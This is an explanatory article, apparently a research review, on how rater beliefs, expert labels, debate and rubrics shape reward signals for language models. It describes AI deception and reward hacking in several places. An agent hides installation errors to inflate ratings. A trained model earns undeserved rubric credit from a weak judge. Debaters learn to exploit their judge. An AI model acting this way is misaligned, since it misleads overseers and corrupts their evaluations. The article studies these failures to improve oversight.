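Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The third explanation in the table just reverses the first one's goal and planner, so it is about equally simple. Another very simple explanation is that raters want to make exactly the choices they make. The researchers argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human bias is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias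 is and when it applies.

A developer can't choose between the explanations from observation alone and also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Standard RLHF already makes one such assumption, which is that raters choose what they want, apart from random error. It therefore treats a choice of 95% as a desire for 95%.

A better assumption for technical questions is that the raters were trying to choose correct answers, since the developer asked them to. But under this assumption, the ratings are evidence only of what raters believe. If a majority chooses the 95% answer, that shows most of them think it is right, and the developer still has to check it another way, such as by calculation.

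### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also have the right goal and reason sensibly but lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this by assuming that raters judge what they see by what they think probably happened:

rater's score = sum over the possibilities of (rater's belief in each × its true value)

In their example, an AI agent tries to install software and can hide any error messages. A rater who sees no error doesn't know whether the agent left the system alone or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent left it alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. With illustrative values, the scores are:

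| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent left the system alone | 0 | No error | −0.5 |
| The installation failed and the agent showed the error | −4 | Error | −4 |
| The installation failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | No error | −0.5 |

A rater who sees no error gives a score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding the error lowers the true value by 1 but raises the rater's score by 3.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one in 97% of comparisons. Hiding errors raises the score unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is at least 80% likely.

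Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the model makes its results look better than they are. They also describe overjustification, in which the model gives up some real value to make a good impression, as when an agent clutters its output with overly long logs. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, a model that is optimal by the raters' scores but not by the true values must show at least one of these two behaviors.

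### Correcting for what raters believe

If the developer knows what raters see and what they conclude from it, it may be possible to work backwards from the scores to the true values. In the software example, set the value of leaving the system alone to 0. The ratings then show that a log without an error scores 3.5 more than a log with one:

0.1 × value of a hidden failure − value of a visible failure = 3.5

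The true values, −5 for a hidden failure and −4 for a visible one, satisfy this equation, but so do +5 and −3, which would make a hidden failure the best outcome. The developer needs another fact, for instance that hiding an error makes a failure worse by 1 point. The true values are then the only solution.

In this example, the ranking of the two failures comes from the developer's added assumption. The developer learns from the ratings only how bad failure is compared with leaving the system alone, and only if they describe the raters' beliefs correctly. A developer who wrongly thought raters considered both possibilities equally likely would calculate −9 and −8. A model trained on those values might be too cautious to attempt an installation.

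Lang and colleagues prove that such ambiguity disappears in some situations but allows arbitrarily bad results in others. In small experiments, they improved performance by modelling what raters could see. Their mathematical analysis assumes the developer already knows the raters' beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is about modelling those beliefs.

Raters on the disease test can see the whole answer, and what they lack is statistical knowledge. The developer could measure the effect of this on similar questions with known answers. Consider replies that subtract the false positive rate from 100% and give 95%. They are badly wrong for a rare disease but right if half the people tested are ill, since 0.5 / 0.525 is about 95%. Suppose raters pick such replies 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. On a new question,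 six out of ten independent raters pick one:

0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ / (0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴) ≈ 22

That result is 22 times as likely if the reply is wrong as it is if the reply is right. If the reply was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, there is now a 96% chance that it is wrong, even though most raters chose it.

To make the correction, the developer must know what raters were trying to do, what they could see, and how often they pick answers of this kind when the answers are right and when they are wrong. Those two rates must also differ. If raters picked the reply 60% of the time whether or not it was right, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, and no number of ratings would help. The developer needs gold labels for similar questions to measure the rates, so a mistake that the developer shares with the raters would pass into the correction.

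Training can also make the measured rates out of date. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, students approved more of the model's wrong programs after the model was trained. Suppose wrong replies about screening tests become so persuasive that raters pick them 85% of the time, and nine out of ten raters pick a new reply. The developer would calculate a 91% chance that this reply is right using the old rates, but only 53% using the new ones. The developer therefore has to measure the rates again whenever the model changes.

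## What changes when experts, or raters with help, do the rating

A developer who can't reliably correct mistaken ratings afterwards can try to collect better ones, for example by hiring people who know the subject, or by giving ordinary raters more time, a search engine or a model that points out flaws. Professionals can still rate incorrectly, though. Most physicians in the surveys got the disease-test question wrong.

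### Whether experts choose different answers

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines how much it matters which group does the rating.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even there, experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of comparisons, counting ties as verdicts, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons where each pair agreed are probably easier than the rest. Across the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners is 2.5% if every split vote counts as a tie and 29.8% under the rule Jha first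 used to settle splits.

Yet the experts' labels and the crowd's labels ranked the six models in the same order. A ranking depends on each model's average, and opposite changes cancel in an average. Suppose two models are compared ten times on the disease test, and each gives the 2% answer in five comparisons while the other gives the 95% answer. Each model wins five times whether experts always pick 2% or crowdworkers always pick 95%. But a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would learn to score the 95% answer higher, while one trained on the experts' labels would learn to score the 2% answer higher.

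The ranking also stayed the same partly by luck. Switching groups changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would change places. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance would be 86%.

Neither result shows that the experts were right. Many of the comparisons have no single correct answer, and experts may care about different qualities. If every comparison had one correct answer, the experts' disagreements with each other would limit their average accuracy to at most 75%. Jha's analysis has no gold labels to show which group is more accurate.

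Replacing crowdworkers with a judge model may not remove their influence. Jha tested three open judge models, and all three agreed with the crowd's verdicts more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data. The models also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the answers. The most consistent judges favored the crowd's verdicts least.

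### What specialists miss in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured experts' accuracy on claims with known answers. They recruited doctoral-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area. Each specialist proposed six research questions, AI agents wrote reports on them, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

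A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers had introduced an error into a sentence from a report, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of them correctly.

That score is lower than the 84% someone would have got by rejecting every claim, since 120 of the 143 test claims contained a planted error. The specialists must have missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the genuine claims they recognised.

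Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' job to reviewing disputed verdicts. An AI agent checked the same claims and, where it disagreed with the recorded verdict, submitted its own with evidence. The specialist compared the two cases and decided whether to change the record. Over three rounds, each with a stronger agent, accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The published percentages for the test claims, converted to counts, show what happened in the first of these rounds:

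| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent alone was right on 73% of the claims, so the specialists and the agent did better together than either did alone. The specialists accepted most of the agent's corrections and only 4 of its 23 false alarms. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the agent had both got wrong. If a physician believed the 95% figure and the agent also marked it correct, the physician would have no reason to check it again.

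No group of specialists repeated the task without an agent, so part of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again. The study was also small. At three reports each, the 15 test reports would have come from about five people. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than those models make on their own.

The three rounds of audits together took about a third of the experts' total time, less than the original labelling, because the experts had fewer claims to reconsider each time. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget for experts should reserve some of it for checking disputed labels.

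### Reward models trained on experts' labels

More accurate labels should produce a better reward model, but the evidence that expert labels do so is indirect. A clean test would have experts and non-experts rate the same pairs of answers, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models on questions with checked answers. No published study seems to have done this for technical questions. MultiPref contains the necessary labels, but Jha tested only judge models and conjectured about the effect on reward models.

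Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, come fairly close. Their dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, has separate groups of raters for different subjects, with three to five people per comparison. Raters could search the web but not use language models. The researchers trained reward models on individual parts of the dataset and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers:

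| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | RM-Bench: all / code | JudgeBench: all / code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No subject requirement | 18,638 | 77.1% / 63.1% | 69.7% / 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 78.4% / 68.5% | 68.9% / 66.7% |
| Code | Software engineering experience | 8,857 | 73.5% / 65.5% | 72.0% / 54.8% |

The science specialists' data produced about as good a reward model as the general data, with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. The raters' knowledge could explain this, but the prompts were different too, so the reason might equally be harder or more informative questions.

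More surprisingly, the reward model trained on experienced programmers' ratings was the worst of the three at judging code on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suspect their instructions were the cause, because they told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks' code questions test only correctness. An expert who follows such instructions may knowingly prefer a well-commented program with a bug. Developers who want to use experts' factual knowledge therefore have to ask them about the facts separately, as Coyne recommends.

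More accurate labels don't always lead to a better trained model either. *EditScore* (2025) trained two reward models for image editing on the same data, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with more accurate labels from GPT-5. Reinforcement learning with the GPT-4.1 version produced a slightly better image editor, even when GPT-5 scored the edits (5.83 against 5.77). The paper attributes this to GPT-4.1's labels producing more widely spread rewards, which made good and bad edits easier to tell apart during training. The difference is small and no human raters took part, but the result suggests that developers should test the trained model as well as the labels.

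### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

If raters vary in knowledge, a developer can try to work out whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each rater's reliability while training a language model on their labels, without any gold labels. They assume that a rater either gives the label that the model would predict or guesses at random:

P(rater gives a label) = w × m + (1 − w) / K

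Here w is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1, m is the probability that the model currently gives to that label, and K is the number of possible labels. Training adjusts the model and every rater's w together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Compared with ordinary training, each label then counts with a weight of:

w × m / (w × m + (1 − w) / K)

Suppose there are four options and the model initially gives each the same probability, so m is 0.25. A label from a rater with w = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, and one from a rater with w = 0.1 gets 0.1. If m for a label later drops to 0.02, the weights fall to 0.42 and 0.01, so even a trusted rater has less influence on that question and an untrusted one has almost none.

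Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had marked as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy and REALM 92.4%, while training on the true labels reached 96.3%. When the researchers kept every rater's label, majority voting reached 84.9% and REALM 93.5%. They had chosen the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, so there was a large difference in accuracy for REALM to detect. In another dataset, where all the raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

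REALM can sometimes overcome a wrong majority. In one simulation with two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, two of three raters were wrong 90% of the time, so only 37% of the labels were right. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary training, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With REALM it scored 76%, close to the 78% it reached with true labels. The model probably leaned towards the right answers from the start, which made the two bad raters look unreliable.

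That would help on the disease test if the model already favoured 2%. If the model favoured 95%, REALM would instead give low scores to the few raters who were right. The simulated raters were also wrong about nearly everything, which made them easy to identify. A physician who is reliable about drug doses but wrong about screening tests would get a high overall score, and REALM would use that score for both subjects unless someone had labelled them as separate tasks.

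REALM also doesn't yet apply directly to RLHF. It needs a fixed list of labels, and Ghiasvand and colleagues used it to fine-tune models with up to 780 million parameters, not to train reward models on preference comparisons. Its estimates are weakest when there are only two possible outcomes, as there usually are in comparisons. In the simulation above, it estimated the reliability of the rater who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28, though it still ranked that rater above the others.

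### Help with searching and checking

Help must expose raters' mistakes, but it doesn't have to make them experts. Non-experts who spent half an hour on each GPQA question showed that more time and a search engine are not always enough. On ordinary preference data, though, a combination of aids improved the reward model trained on the ratings.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same people rate three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. They added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 on several benchmarks:

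| What the raters had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, written by a language model | +1.1 |
| Also a checking procedure, with search engines and language models as tools | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be chance, but the last is too large to be. The procedure required raters to search when checking facts and to have a language model run any code. It also made them responsible for the final judgment. Because the researchers introduced these measures together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

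Showing raters a model's verdict is riskier than showing them evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters from Prolific judged whether each sentence was accurate. Alone, they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

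The fact-checker was less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. When the raters could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of those sentences.

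Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of help. When raters saw the fact-checking model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much and accepted its mistakes. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, however, this evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that included the model's conclusions made them less accurate.

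*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which a model's help led raters to the wrong answer. Three unassisted raters correctly answered "no" to a question about whether someone had hidden the real basis for a trade. Three others saw a model's arguments for both answers, and all chose "yes", although with less confidence than the first group. This case was chosen to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

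A model can also write critiques of possible flaws in an answer. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of CriticGPT, OpenAI's critique model, in which the model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. For someone checking the disease test, a useful critique of a wrong answer would point out that it doesn't account for how rare the disease is. A model that gets the calculation wrong might instead criticise the correct 2% answer, and a rater who can't do the calculation would struggle to tell which critique to believe.

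### Debate between two models

In debate, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and the rater decides which is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the rater only has to follow an argument rather than construct one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

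Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition, participants could question a single model that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). That condition is closer to ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against a persuasive wrong answer.

The improvement is encouraging because the people who improved had often started out wrong, but a coin toss would have scored 50%. There is no good evidence that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, although Carro and colleagues report that it did. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote gave the best result, an increase from 45.8% to 65.3%.

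Judge models benefited less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Letting judges discuss their verdicts could also make those verdicts less accurate. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did.

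Carro and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, because they could quote from it. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In one recent experiment, reinforcement learning through debate improved models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

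On the disease test question, the model defending 2% could count the sick and healthy people who test positive. A rater can check that count with simple arithmetic, even one who first believed the answer was 95%. Raters will have more difficulty when the correct argument is long or technical and the wrong one is short and familiar. If they consistently find the wrong argument easier to believe, the model defending it can win the debate, and training on their verdicts will reward that model for winning.

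## What changes when a written rubric decides the reward

In debate, people still judge answers one at a time. With a rubric, someone lists in advance what a good answer should contain, and a judge model checks every answer against that list. A mistaken belief in one sentence of the rubric can then affect every answer the model writes to that prompt.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the approach to constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applies the same written principles to all prompts. Many newer rubrics cover only one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on such rubrics in medicine and science:

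1. They started with a prompt and a reference answer, which came from an expert or a stronger language model.
2. A language model turned the reference answer into a list of criteria, usually seven or more. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. The researchers gave each label a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.
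4. The model in training wrote 16 answers to the prompt.
5. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer met each criterion.
6. The reward was the weight of the criteria met, divided by the weight of all the criteria.
7. Reinforcement learning made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In another version, the judge model read the whole list and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than adding up weights.

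Neither version requires anyone to read the model's answers, and people contribute only if experts wrote the reference answers. In other projects, experts write the criteria directly. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts also gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with the lowest weights for errors that make an answer harmful or invalid.

### The disease test under two rubrics

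Suppose someone who knows the right answer to the disease-test question writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | 95% answer | 2% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the chance of illness as about 2% | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that false positives outnumber true ones | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises the user to see a doctor | 1 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.2 | 0.8 |

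The raters in the earlier example preferred the 95% answer, but this rubric reverses their ranking. The judge model can apply it without any statistical skill, because it only has to check whether the answer gives a figure of about 2%.

If the rubric's author believes the 95% figure, the first criterion will require "about 95%", and the second will require an explanation that a positive result is wrong only 5% of the time. The 95% answer then scores 1.0 and the 2% answer scores 0. When raters compared the answers, the four in ten who chose 2% kept the score gap small, but a rubric with one author has no minority to offset that author's mistake.

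Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt:

push on an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers give 2% and the other 12 give 95%. Under the correct rubric, the average reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so each 2% answer gets a push of +1.73 and each 95% answer gets −0.58. The false rubric reverses the signs, so training discourages the rare right answers most strongly.

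Giving the false criteria less weight wouldn't necessarily help. If the two kinds of answer differed by only 0.06 in reward, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the pushes would stay the same. A smaller weight helps only if the answers also differ on other criteria.

### Gains in medicine

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

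Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge model gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge model gives a mark after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
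| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain marks by 12 percentage points. It beat marks based on a reference answer by 4.2 points, which is the fairer comparison because both methods used the same information.

HealthBench uses rubrics, so it favours models that have learned to satisfy them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini marked both the training answers and the HealthBench test. GPQA Diamond is a more independent check because each question has one right option. The relative gain over plain marks there was at most 7%, which would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%.

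HealthBench also shows how consistently physicians apply written criteria. Physicians, usually two per case, marked whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. But they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). If we treat every case as having two physicians, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.36, which is modest. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some cases had more than two physicians.

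GPT-4.1, the judge model OpenAI used, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its F1 score, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check and got 0.707. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation, and the rest depended mostly on the particular case.

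### Three ways a rubric can be wrong

| Error | Example from the disease test | Whose judgement decides | Can an expert author reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False criterion | The rubric requires the 95% figure | The author's, or that of whoever wrote the reference answer | Yes, if the expert knows this particular point |
| Missing criterion | Nothing in the rubric penalises telling the user to start chemotherapy | The author's, in choosing what to list | Partly, because experts know the common mistakes |
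| Misapplied criterion | The rubric requires 2%, but the judge model passes an answer that only mentions false positives | The judge model's | Only by wording the criteria more clearly |

### False criteria

A rubric written from a reference answer repeats that answer's mistakes. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, and the rubric lists that starting dose as an essential criterion. If the starting dose were wrong, training would still reward the model for recommending it, whereas an error in FrontierMath's answer key only distorts a test score.

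Mistakes can also come from the prompt. A chemistry question in the same collection is about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. One criterion is that the answer explains how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a model that pointed out the error might lose credit.

Some criteria require a number that nobody could know. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a question that left out a figure needed for a calculation. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the missing information, while the model-written rubric rewarded assuming a value, such as 3%, and doing the arithmetic correctly.

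A judge model that knows the truth might refuse to apply a false criterion. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and asking judge models to mark answers strictly by the reference. On science questions with a plausible wrong reference, GPT-5 gave the verdict the reference called for 98% of the time, and GPT-4o 77%. With a wrong reference taken at random from another question, GPT-5 still did so 95% of the time, but GPT-4o's rate fell to 50%.

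Some judge models resist an absurd reference answer but mostly accept a plausible one, and 95% is a plausible answer to the disease test. A judge model that overrides the rubric isn't a reliable safeguard, because it will also override a correct criterion when the model itself is wrong.

A second expert can catch some false criteria. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed. If the disputed criteria were spread at random across rubrics, about 53% of rubrics with 12 criteria would contain at least one (1 − 0.939¹²). As with raters, agreement between experts doesn't show that a criterion is true.

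### Missing criteria

A response can meet every criterion and still contain a serious mistake that its rubric doesn't mention. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks.

Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in medicine in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They had a model that had not seen the rubric insert a single error into an otherwise unchanged answer. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance about chest pain. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

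Rubrics from HealthBench and two other medical tests often gave an answer the same score with or without an error. In one example, an answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and lost no marks. The rubrics were better at catching errors that contradicted a fact they named than errors nobody had anticipated.

In a separate test, the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts from a set of detailed rubrics. For hard-to-detect errors, the share of pairs in which the correct and false answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against outside sources both helped, but both also flagged some of the original answers.

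Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for gaps in the rubric before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. This process would probably catch the chemotherapy advice. However, if all the models treated the 95% figure as true, the process would not detect the error.

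### Misapplied criteria

Even when a rubric is true and complete, the reward depends on how the judge model applies it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models of different quality to supply the rewards in separate training runs. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers using the same rubrics.

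Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. During training, the model judged by GPT-4o-mini increasingly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. When it began to earn credit for medical criteria it had previously missed, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of those new credits early on and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

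Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, which the disease test can illustrate:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. It might give 2% without the explanation that the criterion also required.
- In 35%, the judge model credited something the answer never stated. The answer might count the positive results without calculating a percentage.
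- In 29%, the match was too loose. The answer might discuss false positives in general when the criterion required a comparison with true ones.

The proportions were similar for both judge models, so the stronger one made fewer mistakes of much the same kinds.

Judge models can also be too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that met a criterion by explaining a GitHub filter. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer for not calling the filter necessary, which the criterion didn't require. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), twelve programs changed a setting to the same effect, but the judge model gave them different verdicts on that change.

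### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Using a better judge model didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the base model's answers. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they weren't.

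They also rated particular qualities on a seven-point scale without using the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Language models wrote the training rubrics, and most of the criteria rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalised false or unwanted content carried 8.6%. An answer that wrongly puts the chance of illness at 95% can still meet a presence-based criterion such as "Mentions the false positive rate", but it would fail one that penalises errors, such as "Makes no false claim about the chance of illness".

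During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added about 13.4 points to the reward (0.902 × 14.9), and the fall subtracted only about 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0).

Answers also grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing a mistake, and one with 40 claims has an 87% chance. A rubric that rewards each extra fact can increase the number of errors even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

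This is strong evidence that the rubric and the overall judgements diverged, but weaker evidence about which was right. No people took part in the comparison, and the three models may share biases, such as one against long answers. The researchers also ran each training setup only once, and the link between presence-based criteria and errors is a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern on clinical questions, with several training runs per method. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage was the model's score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness was its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on for many conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

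Training on summed criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in unnecessary text. A judge model scored the answers, so clinicians still need to confirm the drop in appropriateness.

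Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the model improved on one while getting much worse on the other. So a high total score doesn't guarantee a good answer, even when experts write the criteria.

### Criteria that must hold together

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to criteria missing from the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to adding up the scores for each criterion, because a model can make up for missing the crucial point by meeting many easy criteria.

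Suppose a rubric for the disease test gives 5 points for the right figure and 1 point for each of 12 smaller criteria. Four of the smaller ones concern the calculation, such as mentioning false positives and how rare the disease is. A short answer gives 2% and meets those four, while a long answer says 95% but mentions everything on the list:

| How the rubric counts criteria | Short 2% answer | Long 95% answer |
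|---|---|---|
| Adds them up separately | 9 of 17 points (53%) | 12 of 17 points (71%) |
| Counts the figure and its four related criteria only if all five hold | 9 of 17 points (53%) | 8 of 17 points (47%) |

The second row uses the idea behind the paper's remedy, protocol-level rubrics. These rubrics divide a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. The model earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the model makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

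The researchers checked the incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward:

| Edit | Separate criteria | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Merely paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so under separate criteria, deleting the key advice cost no more than that.

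After training with protocol-level rubrics, the model scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Both scores were better than after training with separate criteria, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The paper defends this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out most of what the detailed criteria required.

The researchers also grouped the original criteria without changing their wording, to isolate the effect of grouping. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The way criteria are combined matters, but missing criteria may also explain some of the remaining loss.

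Grouping criteria would make a false one more harmful. If one criterion in the group required the 95% figure, a correct answer would lose all the group's points, including those for explaining false positives well.

### Dropping criteria at random

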